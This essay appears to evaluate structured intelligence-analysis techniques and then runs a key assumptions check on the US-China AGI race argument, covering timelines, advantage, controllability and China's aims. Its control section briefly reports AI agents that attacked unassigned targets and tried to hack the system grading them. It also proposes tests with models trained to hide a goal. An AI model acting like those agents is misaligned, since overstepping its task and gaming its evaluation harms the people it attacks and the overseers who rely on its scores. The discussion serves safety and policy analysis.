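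### Competing hypotheses in a small example

Suppose a neighbouring army is gathering near the border, and analysts want to know whether it is there for an exercise or an attack. They put the hypotheses in columns and the evidence in rows, then rate how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent).

| Evidence | Exercise | Attack |
|---|---|---|
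| Troops are gathering near the border | 1 | 1 |
| The army has moved blood supplies forward | −1 | 2 |
| Officers' families are staying in the border towns | 1 | −1 |
| Soldiers still have leave booked for next week | 1 | −1 |
| Total of the negative ratings | −1 | −2 |

The troops near the border fit both hypotheses equally well, so the analysts can drop that row. This is the most useful idea in the method, because alarming evidence often doesn't help distinguish one explanation from another. The analysts then add up only the negative ratings and treat the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, here the exercise, as the most likely. They then check whether the result depends on one or two items, report their conclusion, and choose indicators to watch.

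The scoring rule throws away useful information, however. Suppose that an army is 16 times as likely to move blood supplies forward before an attack as before an exercise, and that each of the other two clues is twice as likely before an exercise. If the clues are independent, together they favour an attack by

16 ÷ (2 × 2) = 4 to 1.

Analysts who started with even odds should now think an attack 80 per cent likely, yet an exercise still scores better in the matrix. Even if they had given the blood supplies the lowest available rating for an exercise, −2, the two explanations would only have tied.

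The matrix also does not account for how likely each hypothesis was beforehand. If the chance of an attack was 10 per cent before these clues arrived, it should now be about 31 per cent, not 80. Dhami et al. (2019) point out that the method can depart from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, when some hypotheses start out much likelier than others. This applies to surprise attacks, which start out as the much less likely hypothesis.

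Heuer's reason for concentrating on negative evidence resembles the principle in the philosophy of science that observations can refute a general law but never prove it. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. But intelligence analysts mostly deal with particular claims, such as the claim that Iran is developing a nuclear weapon, which a single report can seldom refute.

### A test on fifty analysts

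Heuer's chapter on the method, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, calls it "a surprisingly effective, proven process". The CIA's primer makes a similar claim without citing any evidence. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, tested this claim on fifty British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months in the job. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to learn the method and use it on the task. The other half could reason however they liked and were trained afterwards.

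The analysts read about a man detained in an imaginary region with four tribes. They learned the size of each tribe and how common 12 characteristics were in it, such as being under 40 or speaking a certain language. They also learned which of these characteristics the man had, and then gave the probability that he belonged to each tribe. Since all the figures were exact, the researchers could calculate the correct answers, assuming that the characteristics were independent of each other within each tribe.

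| Tribe | Share of the population | Correct probability for the detained man |
|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 46% |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% |

Analysts who used the method were off by an average of 26 percentage points, compared with 21 for those who did not. Random numbers would have been off by 33. The difference between the groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14), so the experiment does not show that the method made analysts less accurate. But any benefit is probably small, since the plausible range for the method's effect ran from about 2 points better to 11 points worse.

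Both groups also made an elementary mistake with their probabilities. The four should have added up to 100 per cent, because the man could belong to only one tribe, but the total averaged 154 per cent among analysts working without the method and 177 per cent among those using it.

Mandel and colleagues then corrected the answers statistically. If an analyst's answers were 20, 30, 40 and 30, which total 120, the correction took 5 from each to give the closest set that adds up to 100. This alone cut the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging the corrected answers of all fifty analysts cut it to 9, 61 per cent below the original.

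That is a large improvement, but the starting point was very poor. Someone who said 25 per cent for every tribe would have been wrong by only 13.5 points, which beats the typical analyst even after the correction. Someone who ignored all 12 clues and simply repeated the population shares would have been wrong by

(3 + 5 + 16 + 14) ÷ 4 = 9.5 points,

almost as good as the fifty analysts combined. The researchers themselves found that averaging random answers reduced error by a similar amount, because averages move away from extreme numbers. However, averaging the analysts' answers also put the tribes in a more accurate order, which averaging random answers did not do. The analysts evidently had some real insight into the problem that their individual answers obscured.

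*Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) summarises the analysts' written notes, which show that 80 per cent of the untrained group drew a matrix of their own accord. Most of the trained group broke the rule about counting only negative evidence. The experiment is therefore a fair test of giving analysts this training, but a poor test of whether laying out evidence in a table helps.

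### Further experiments

Defenders of the method can object that real intelligence never comes with exact percentages. To address this, Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 Canadian graduates six cases of graffiti made by either a gang member or a street artist. The evidence came in phrases such as "highly likely" and from informants with official reliability codes. Participants first said what probability each phrase or code meant to them, so the researchers could check whether each participant's conclusions followed from their own reading of the evidence. Those who used the method did no better on these checks than those who didn't. However, participants did not have to be intelligence analysts, and because the cases had no correct answers, the experiment could test only whether their reasoning was consistent.

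Karvetski and Mandel also describe an experiment in which people using the method counted two perfectly correlated clues as separate pieces of evidence. Making the overlap more obvious made the mistake worse. An analyst who did this with the reports on Iraq's mobile biological weapons would have counted one unreliable source several times.

The method has also not done well at reducing confirmation bias, which is its main purpose. Whitesmith (2020), in *Cognitive Bias in Intelligence Analysis*, tested the version that the British government teaches its analysts, using a case adapted from the intelligence on Iraq's weapons. The method had no significant effect on confirmation bias, or on the tendency to weigh evidence differently depending on the order in which it arrives. Her sample was small, with only about a 45 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so the study could have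 missed a moderate benefit.

The layout of the matrix may be part of the problem. Dhami and colleagues gave 161 students and staff at a British university the same evidence in three formats. With the standard matrix, which puts hypotheses in columns, 62 per cent chose the answer that people reach when they count only supporting evidence. With plain text, 67 per cent chose it, and with a matrix that put the hypotheses in rows, 39 per cent did. If others can repeat this result, agencies could switch to the new layout at almost no cost.

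A second study by the same team suggests that the method may address a fault many analysts don't have. Of 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets, only 19 per cent relied solely on supporting evidence, while 66 per cent balanced the evidence on both sides. But they received a matrix with the ratings already filled in, so the study did not test for confirmation bias in how analysts search for and interpret reports, where it can also occur.

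Across six published experiments, the full method has had little or no overall benefit. A less rigid procedure may do better. In a 2020 experiment, people recruited online solved intelligence-style problems with no help, with a technique whose steps came in a fixed order, or with a web tool called TRACE that let them choose how to proceed. The researchers scored the reasoning of TRACE users highest. The fixed technique had no matrix and counted supporting evidence, so the experiment did not directly test Heuer's method. It also measured the quality of people's reasoning, and better reasoning may not lead to more accurate conclusions.

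### Overcorrection and noise

In 2018, Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, David Mandel and Philip Tetlock raised two theoretical objections to structured techniques in general. One is that correcting a bias can create the opposite bias. Trainers warn analysts against overconfidence, but studies of real intelligence forecasts have found analysts underconfident. If events that analysts call 70 per cent likely happen 85 per cent of the time, an exercise that makes them doubt themselves and say 60 per cent will make their forecasts worse. An agency needs to know which way its analysts err before it tries to correct them, and most agencies have not kept the records needed to find out. The same problem arose when Team B pushed up estimates of Soviet forces that were already too high.

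The other objection is that dividing a judgement into many small steps can add noise, meaning random differences between people who see the same evidence. Mandel and colleagues give an example in which three analysts agree about the evidence but reach different conclusions. All three think that five reports count mildly against hypothesis A and that three reports count more strongly against hypothesis B. They each give A a total of −5, but they differ on how bad a fit must be to earn a −2. The first analyst gives B three ratings of −2, for a total of −6, and so favours A. The second gives B a total of −5, which is a tie. The third gives B a total of −3 and so favours B.

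Structure can sometimes reduce the noise in unaided judgement, depending on how clearly the instructions define each step. The instructions for analysis of competing hypotheses do not define "consistent", so one analyst may take it to mean how likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, and another how likely the hypothesis is given the evidence. These probabilities can be very different. For example, an army planning an attack will almost always gather troops, but gathering troops is weak evidence of a coming attack because most armies that do so never attack.

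### The case for transparency and insight

Many practitioners think these experiments measure the wrong thing. In *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, Gustafson argues that the techniques force analysts to articulate their reasoning and examine alternatives. A colleague or a minister can then see where an argument is weak. Heuer thought the quality of analysis was a better standard than its accuracy, because a good analyst can be unlucky. In 2010, when people suggested testing his method, he replied that he would "stick with my common sense judgment" unless the test exactly matched how the agencies used it.

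Transparency is an advantage if the written record shows how the analyst reached the conclusion. RAND's review gives some support for this, since papers built on assumption checks separated assumptions from judgements particularly clearly. But in one of its samples, most papers with scenarios did not explain where the scenarios came from.

Among the fifty British analysts, those using competing hypotheses were much better at identifying which clues were useful. Their ratings correlated at 0.68 with the clues' true value, compared with 0.17 for the other group. Yet within that group, the analysts who rated the clues best were hardly any more accurate in their answers than the rest. Among the analysts left to themselves, better ratings did go with better answers. The method seems to have helped people fill in a good matrix without helping them use it. A supervisor who saw the careful reasoning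 in one of those matrices might have trusted the conclusion more than it deserved.

Insight is harder to test, because a technique may be worth using even if it produces only one important idea in fifty attempts. Researchers could still measure it by counting how often the true explanation of an old case appears anywhere on analysts' lists, with and without a technique. To test transparency, they could plant an error in a set of reports and see whether readers find it more often when the analysts have shown their working. Until practitioners run tests like these, it is reasonable to hope that structured techniques improve transparency and insight, but there is much less evidence on either than on accuracy.

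### Methods with measured gains

Several methods other than structured techniques have measurably improved judgements, and some take less time than filling in a matrix. Defenders of structured techniques sometimes tell critics that agencies cannot "do nothing" about bias, but agencies could use these other methods instead.

Averaging is the simplest. Mandel and colleagues found that most of its benefit came from combining just three analysts. The arithmetic explains why. Suppose that each analyst's estimate contains a shared error of 10 points, perhaps from a false report they have all read, and an individual error that is typically 20 points. If the individual errors are independent, the typical error of an average of *n* analysts is

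√(10² + 20² ÷ *n*).

The error is about 22 points for one analyst, 15 for the average of three, and 10 for the average of fifty. Averaging removes individual errors but not the error analysts share, so it does not cure groupthink. It works best if analysts write down their estimates before hearing anyone else's.

An agency can also adjust its probabilities after analysts have given them. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* reports an experiment in which making people's probabilities add up correctly improved accuracy every time. Giving extra weight to the most consistent people is riskier, and Collins, Mandel and Karvetski (2023) found that it sometimes reduced accuracy. An agency can correct for underconfidence too. If its records show that its 70 per cent forecasts come true 85 per cent of the time, it can tell readers to treat the next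 one as 85 per cent. This correction requires scored forecasts and will mislead readers if the analysts' habits change.

Brief training in Bayesian reasoning can also help. In an earlier study that Karvetski and Mandel describe, analysts judged the probabilities of two opposing hypotheses and then chose between them. Only 53 per cent consistently chose the hypothesis they had rated more likely. After a short lesson using diagrams that showed how many cases in a group fit each description, 83 per cent did.

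The most realistic comparison comes from a classified prediction market in the US intelligence agencies, where analysts forecast the same kinds of events as in their ordinary work and can see the group's combined estimate. The market's forecasts were substantially more accurate than the ones analysts produced on the same questions by conventional methods. But the people in the market had volunteered, received clear feedback on their results, and were under less pressure to be cautious. These conditions may explain their advantage as much as the averaging of their forecasts does.

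All these methods need a question with a definite answer and a numerical probability. They can improve an estimate of whether Egypt will attack this month, but they can't generate the idea that Egypt might start a war it doesn't expect to win. Someone has to think of that first, and a structured technique or a dissenter might help. It therefore makes sense to use challenge methods to look for shared errors and missing hypotheses, and averaging and scoring to produce the final probabilities.

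Language models could make structured techniques much cheaper to use and test. When Scott Roberts tried extracting assumptions with GPT-4, the model produced a list, but his attempt did not show whether such a list improves anyone's forecast. A model could also fill in the same matrix a hundred times, which would show how much the conclusion varies when the evidence stays the same. Averaging those answers would remove much of the random variation but not the mistakes the model makes every time, so the agency would still need people, or differently trained models, that make different mistakes.

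## The AGI race argument: timing, advantage and control

*Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, 2026) reports that leaders in Washington broadly accept that competition over AI will affect the relative strength of the United States and China. A belief shared by so many influential people is a good subject for a key assumptions check. The first step is to write out the argument in full, because its supporters usually leave several premises unstated, as the researcher Mateusz notes in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis.

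Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, did much to popularise the argument with the 2024 essay series that includes *The Free World Must Prevail*. A commission that advises Congress on China then recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. A more recent statement of the argument is *2028*, which Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, published in May 2026. It describes one possible future in which the United States and its allies have a commanding lead over China in 2028, and another in which China is almost level.

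Anthropic accepts most of the race argument's premises but not quite its conclusion. It thinks the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and it mainly recommends keeping advanced chips and copies of American models away from Chinese developers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since called for slower progress. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes a passage from November in which he still opposes a pause.

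The full argument needs six premises.

| Premise | Advocate | In the advocate's words |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI that transforms national power will arrive within a few years | Anthropic | "2028, when we expect transformative AI systems to have arrived" |
| 2. The first state to have it will gain a large and lasting advantage | Aschenbrenner | "Superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage" |
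| 3. That state can control what it builds | Amodei | "I believe it is possible to build AI safely" |
| 4. China's leaders are pursuing it, or would whatever the United States does | Anthropic | "highly motivated to establish China as the leading AI power" |
| 5. The United States can keep its lead | Anthropic | "it may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead" |
| 6. Nobody can verify agreed restraint, or it would not last | Amodei | "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable" |

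The first three premises concern AI itself, and the case for racing is much weaker if any one of them is false. If transformative AI is decades away, there is no need to hurry. If the winner's advantage soon fades, a country that comes second can recover. And if nobody can control the AI, the winner has gained nothing it can use.

### How soon

Anthropic pictures transformative AI as a "country of geniuses in a data center". In January 2025 Amodei expected AI to become smarter than almost all humans at almost everything in 2026 or 2027. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, points out in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI, that the date has since slipped by a year or two. Ding has heard that AGI is two years away ever since he began working on AI governance in 2017.

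But people who expected slow progress have a worse record. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). He included his own forecasts, which were more optimistic than most.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
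| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a person would need | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | OpenAI published a solution to one in September 2026 |

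AI has most clearly exceeded sceptics' expectations in mathematics. Todd himself had suspected that AI might do well on problems with known answers but still struggle to find anything new. He gave it a 7 per cent chance of solving a problem like those on the Millennium Prize list by the end of 2027. When Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, made a bolder prediction in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium problems, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

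The results are also evidence against the claim that AI companies' forecasts are mostly hype. Todd found that what company leaders expected within six months generally took six to 18 months. Anthropic's forecast was for about two years ahead, so applying the same ratio would put transformative AI between 2028 and 2032. This estimate is rough, because the ratio for short forecasts may not hold for longer ones.

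In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared AI progress with *AI 2027*, a scenario they helped to write. In February 2026 they estimated that progress was at 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and calculated that at this rate AI would go from fully automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. They expected progress to be slower than this because computing power and research staff will probably not keep growing as fast, but that expectation left out any help from AI itself. By July their preliminary estimate had risen to about 75 per cent.

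The strongest objection to the premise is that none of these measures is a measure of national power. Todd acknowledges that AI has not yet had a large effect on GDP or employment, and he and most other forecasters expected this. Mathematics and programming also suit AI because a system can often check its answers quickly, which nobody can do with a war plan. Forecasters tend to predict things they can measure, so Todd's comparison may exaggerate how far AI has exceeded expectations in general. Revenue is harder to dismiss, because customers are unlikely to pay $100 billion a year for something they do not use.

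This premise is "correct with some caveats" on the three-grade scale of the key assumptions check. There is strong evidence that AI will be extremely capable within a few years, but much less evidence that it will transform national power by then.

The task lengths in the table offer a way to check the rating. Todd's own forecast of six hours by the end of 2026 seems to be on track, which would mean that the length doubled in the eight months after April. Another year at that rate would give

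6 × 2^(12 ÷ 8) ≈ 17 hours.

If the figure is still below eight hours at the end of 2027, 2028 will look much too early. A large rise in productivity that economists can trace to AI would justify changing the rating to "basically solid".

### How long an advantage would last

Aschenbrenner's "decisive economic and military advantage" resembles what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead sufficient for "complete world domination". Mateusz separates four claims about it:

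1. AI could in principle give a superpower this kind of advantage.
2. It would be good for the United States to get it first.
3. The United States can build such AI soon enough to justify the investment.
4. Trying to build it is the best American option, even after rivals have reacted.

Someone can accept the first two claims and reject the others. Mateusz doubts that the United States can build such AI soon, and warns that if it can't, a race may leave both countries worse off, because each would have more dangerous weapons and neither could dominate the other.

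Anthropic argues for a temporary lead rather than world domination, and thinks that being 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028 would be "enormously advantageous". That may be true, but a country should accept much less risk for a temporary lead than for a permanent one.

The strongest argument for a lasting advantage is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. If the developer with the best model also improves fastest, its lead grows. Ball (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that Amodei says this process has begun across the industry, including at Anthropic.

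In a RAND simulation, the outcome depended heavily on self-improvement. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) modelled two rival economies, one of which began with a lead of three months to two years. The gap tended to close in about a fifth of the 4,000 runs, but in about half, the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years.

These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on the ranges of values that Sytsma chose. He drew the number that represents self-improvement at random from between −0.30 and 0.50. A positive number means that a technological lead feeds its own growth, and five eighths of that range is positive. About 2,500 of the runs therefore assumed self-improvement from the start. They account for 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that ended in a hundredfold gap. The gap therefore appeared in about

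1,942 ÷ 2,500 ≈ 78 per cent

of the runs with self-improvement, and in about

82 ÷ 1,500 ≈ 5 per cent

of the runs without it. The simulation is useful for showing what follows if self-improvement widens a lead, but it can't tell us whether it will.

Two other results bear on Anthropic's case. A longer head start hardly changed how often the follower caught up, but extreme gaps appeared in about 42 per cent of runs with a three-month lead and 60 per cent of those with a two-year lead. The hundredfold gap also took about ten years to appear, even with self-improvement. A follower could not safely wait that long, because once the leader was five times richer, even the strongest countermeasures prevented the extreme gap in only about 12 per cent of these cases.

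Ding's main objection is that inventions take a long time to come into wide use. He studied more than ten technologies with uses across the whole economy and found that they spread slowly. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mostly through communications, transport and logistics, and less through new weapons. Anthropic, by contrast, expects a government to field a new military AI capability in "weeks, not years". Ding traces this claim to a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where the development cycle has shrunk to weeks, but an army fighting for survival may adopt new equipment much faster than one at peace.

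Electricity needed power lines and rebuilt factories, but new software can run on existing computers, so it can affect cybersecurity very quickly. With access to Anthropic's model Mythos Preview, the developers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month of 2026 than in all of 2025. An attacker who had the model first could have exploited bugs like these. However, this kind of advantage may be brief, because attackers can't use a fixed bug against a target that has installed the update.

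Self-improving AI might also help organisations adopt it, which no earlier technology could do. Ding gives this possibility only a paragraph. He describes an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a while they spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI output, and they had to redesign their jobs. Ding reasons that a whole army or economy would find such changes much harder. He is probably right, but it is also impressive that three people could build a product this way.

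Nuclear weapons are a more serious obstacle to domination. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not let one nuclear power safely conquer another. The attacker would have to destroy every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden warhead at almost the same time, without being able to rehearse. Otherwise it would need a nearly perfect defence, and the opponent could respond with decoys or by smuggling bombs into the attacker's cities. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, where the side that cares more may bid more risk, rather than to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins.

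This is a good argument against military domination, but a country can lose markets, allies and influence without anyone invading it. Fearon also accepts that better targeting could help an army seize territory such as Taiwan. A country that could disable its enemy's communications while protecting its own might gain a great deal in the short run. Even a mistaken belief in AGI's power could be dangerous. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, points out that a government might attack because it fears its rival will soon be able to disarm it.

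Superior power does not always produce the desired political result either. Mateusz cites Vietnam and Afghanistan, where the United States failed despite being far stronger than its opponents. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* makes a similar point about the "wonder-weapons" that AGI might produce.

A large advantage for a year or two seems plausible, especially in cyber operations. But the premise requires the advantage to last, and that assumption should be rated "unsupported or questionable".

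Competition among American AI companies could provide better evidence. The leading ones all have access to the most advanced chips, so export controls do not distort the comparison. If the first company to automate most of its research then pulls steadily ahead, the premise will deserve a higher rating. If the others keep catching up within months, self-improvement alone probably won't give a country a lasting lead.

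### Control

Amodei believes that people can build AI safely, but writes that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". For at least one prominent opponent of a pause, then, the case against pausing depends on the assumption that people can control AI.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives the best case for the premise. He argues that whether developers lose control depends on how carefully they train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. The chance of disaster is therefore not fixed, as it would be in a roll of the dice. Anthropic adds that close competition puts companies under pressure to release models without enough testing. If so, a country with a comfortable lead can be more careful, and staying ahead of China could make control easier.

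Sarah Kreps makes a different case for speed in the collection that includes Fearon's chapter. She worries about a long period in which governments don't know how close their rivals are to AGI, because they could easily miscalculate. A faster and more open race would shorten that period. This might reduce the risk of war, but it would not help anyone control the resulting AI.

AI companies now make part of the case against the premise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that developers must improve AI's capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. One reason, in Ball's summary, was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a large group of AI agents attacked targets nobody had told them to attack and tried to hack the system grading their work. In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed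 training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

Lifland thinks Amodei is still too optimistic. He doubts that researchers will know with high confidence within a year or two how to make superintelligent AI share human goals. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the current American lead over China. If he is right, the United States cannot make AI safe just by getting ahead and then using its lead for safety research.

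The premise that control will succeed is "unsupported or questionable", because it needs evidence in its favour and the head of a leading developer says that safety work is not keeping up. None of this proves that control will fail.

Blind tests could improve the rating. One team would train a model to pursue a hidden goal, and outside evaluators with full access would try to discover it. Confidence would be much better justified if they succeeded almost every time, including with the most capable models. Developers would also have to show they could remove the goal once the evaluators had found it.

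If control fails, it doesn't matter who was first. The physicist Max Tegmark, whom Mateusz quotes, calls this a "suicide race", because both sides lose if either crosses the finish line. The risk of losing control can outweigh the benefit of racing even when failure is far from certain. Suppose racing raises the United States' chance of being first from 60 to 90 per cent, but makes both countries hurry, so that the chance that the winner controls its AI falls from 80 to 50 per cent. The chance that the United States is first and controls its AI then falls from 48 to 45 per cent.

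| Outcome | The US holds back | The US races |
|---|---|---|
| The US is first and in control | 48% | 45% |
| China is first and in control | 32% | 5% |
| Nobody is in control | 20% | 50% |

With these invented figures, racing makes a Chinese victory much less likely and a US victory slightly less likely. Racing therefore makes sense only to someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be worse than losing control altogether.

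If racing reduced the chance of control only to 70 per cent, the United States would be first and in control 63 per cent of the time, and nobody would be in control 30 per cent of the time. Many people would then reasonably prefer to race. The case for racing therefore depends on how much safety a country gives up by hurrying, which advocates of racing seldom estimate.

Self-improvement also creates a tension between the second and third premises. It is the best reason to expect a lasting advantage, but it could make AI harder to control. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that one of the principles Amodei now proposes for legislation is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

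Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of self-improvement fast enough to give the leader a lasting advantage, and that there would be no lasting advantage without it. Developers keep control in 40 per cent of cases with self-improvement and 80 per cent of cases without it. The overall chance of control is then 60 per cent. A team that treated the premises as independent would multiply 50 by 60 per cent and conclude that both hold 30 per cent of the time. The correct figure is

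0.5 × 0.4 = 20 per cent,

because the advantage exists only in the cases where control is harder.

### Ding's seven assumptions

Ding's reply to Anthropic, written about two weeks after the company's paper, is close to an outsider's key assumptions check. He lists seven assumptions and calls them all unfounded. The last column of the table shows their ratings on the usual scale.

| Assumption, as Ding puts it | His objection | Rating |
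|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI arrives in two years, so only actions in that period will decide the competition | Forecasts of this kind keep slipping | Correct with some caveats on the date; questionable on the rest |
| AI capabilities will spread almost immediately | Earlier technologies took decades | Questionable outside cyber operations |
| If Chinese models are close to American ones, China will win at adopting them | Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate | Questionable |
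| There are only two possible futures | Companies already combine American and Chinese AI | Questionable |
| If a Chinese lab had built a model like Mythos first, the Communist Party would have had first access | The relevant Chinese rules are ambiguous | Correct with some caveats |
| Chinese labs depend on copying American models through their outputs | Anthropic, which paid $1.5 billion to settle claims that it pirated books, is a poor accuser | Not rated: the objection is about Anthropic |
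| Close competition discourages responsible development | In one theoretical model, extra competitors can make things safer at high levels of capability | Correct with some caveats |

The list is most useful on the spread of technology, because Anthropic gives little evidence for its claim about "weeks" and Ding has studied the subject for years. He also explains that timing matters for policy because export controls may encourage China to develop its own chips, a risk that is easier to justify if AI will transform national power in two years than if it will take at least ten.

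However, Ding's own check has faults by the standard he applies to Anthropic. He criticises the company for ignoring evidence against its views but doesn't say what evidence would change his. His mockery of short timelines looks less justified now than it did in May, at least on AI's capabilities. He also overstates some of Anthropic's claims. The company wrote that China could gain an advantage if it adopted AI faster, but did not predict that it would, and it called its two futures hypothetical.

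A rating scale would have helped him separate the weak assumptions from the uncertain ones. He lists the claim about Mythos as unfounded but admits in a footnote that it has "some validity". He also lists the assumption about the effect of competition on safety as unfounded, though he says in another footnote that researchers should look more closely at that effect.

Ding also had a position to defend, since his book on technology and the rise of great powers emphasises how widely a country uses new technology. But that makes him an authentic dissenter, and such people may be scarce. He notes that many of those best qualified to criticise Anthropic's paper now work for the company or hope to.

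The most important omission from Ding's list of seven assumptions is that the United States could control the AI it builds. The whole case for getting there first depends on this. Anthropic's paper, from which he took his assumptions, discusses safety mainly in terms of testing, safeguards and misuse. An outsider who starts from someone else's argument can easily miss a premise that the argument does not discuss.

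## The AGI race argument: China's aims, the American lead and restraint

The remaining premises of the race argument concern China's aims, the American lead and whether restraint is possible. American policy affects all three, so officials who act on these premises may change whether they are true.

### China's aims

The premise about China's leaders combines the claim that they are racing to AGI now with the claim that they would race if they saw a chance of winning. A large Chinese AGI programme would support both claims. The lack of such a programme counts mainly against the first, because even a government willing to race has no reason to start while it thinks AGI is far away.

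China's published plans suggest that it is not racing to build AGI now. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national AI strategy, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The initiative promotes the use of AI in industry, mainly to strengthen the economy and cope with demographic problems. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which commits the government to very little. The government also has not pooled the country's computing power for one big project. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose artificial intelligence".

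China's behaviour over chips is better evidence of its aims than its plans are, because it involves a sacrifice. The most advanced chip that the United States lets China buy is Nvidia's H200. But Beijing makes its companies get approval before buying any, according to Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, and American sales apparently still stood at zero in the spring of 2026. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described "a paucity of orders" and said that China was trying to build its own chip industry. Beijing might accept slower progress now in return for independence later if it expected a long competition, but it would probably want every good chip it could get if it expected AGI within two years.

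The best evidence for a race comes from Chinese companies. The heads of several, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, have said they want to build AGI. Transformer notes that these companies invest far less than their American rivals. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. But the Chinese companies also have fewer chips available to buy, so their lower spending doesn't prove that they are less ambitious. Graylin, who stresses how independently the companies operate, accepts that the state can direct them when it thinks critical national interests are at stake, so Beijing might not need its own AGI programme.

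Reports of espionage add little evidence that China is seeking AGI. American security services reportedly suspect that a businesswoman close to Nvidia's then chief executive was working for Chinese intelligence. China's foreign ministry calls the accusation "groundless", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nvidia says its board has no reason to believe that anyone compromised company secrets. Even if the suspicion is correct, China has many reasons besides AGI to want information about chips.

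"Super intelligence" is President Trump's new name for AI in general, so the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that the White House announced in September 2026 does not show that Beijing has started to plan for superintelligence. Counting mentions of superintelligence in joint announcements would therefore wrongly suggest a dramatic shift. China's foreign ministry said that it respects the term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). The Chinese government's version of the announcement, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside the American one, uses "AI".

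In a key assumptions check, the claim that China is racing now is "unsupported or questionable", but the claim that it would race if it saw a chance is "correct with some caveats". In 2017 China set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, and it has capable companies that it can direct. American agencies have also misjudged a rival before, when they thought in the 1960s that the Soviet Union was content to stay behind in missiles.

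However, the race argument depends on China racing *whatever the United States does*, and neither claim shows that it would. A government that responds to opportunities may also respond to threats, and might feel less need to hurry if its rival slowed down.

The first claim would deserve a higher rating if Beijing took control of its companies' computing power or told them to buy as many H200 chips as they could. The second would deserve a lower rating if Beijing held back a model for safety reasons when releasing it would have put China in the lead.

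### The American lead

Graylin wrote in the spring of 2026 that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had narrowed from an estimated 12 to 14 months to two or three. He gives no source for the newer figure, and the size of the gap depends on what one measures. He says Chinese models are ahead at generating video. They also took four of the top six places in April's usage ranking on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many companies' models, though their low price is part of the appeal. Comparisons of released models also miss any that companies haven't released. Even a gap twice Graylin's figure would be far below the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes the United States can lock in.

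Chips are the main reason to think the United States can stay ahead. Bessent and Graylin disagree about policy, but both think China has a serious disadvantage in making them. Bessent says China is "probably many years behind", and Graylin, who wants looser export controls, puts Chinese chip manufacturing one to two generations behind the most advanced in the West.

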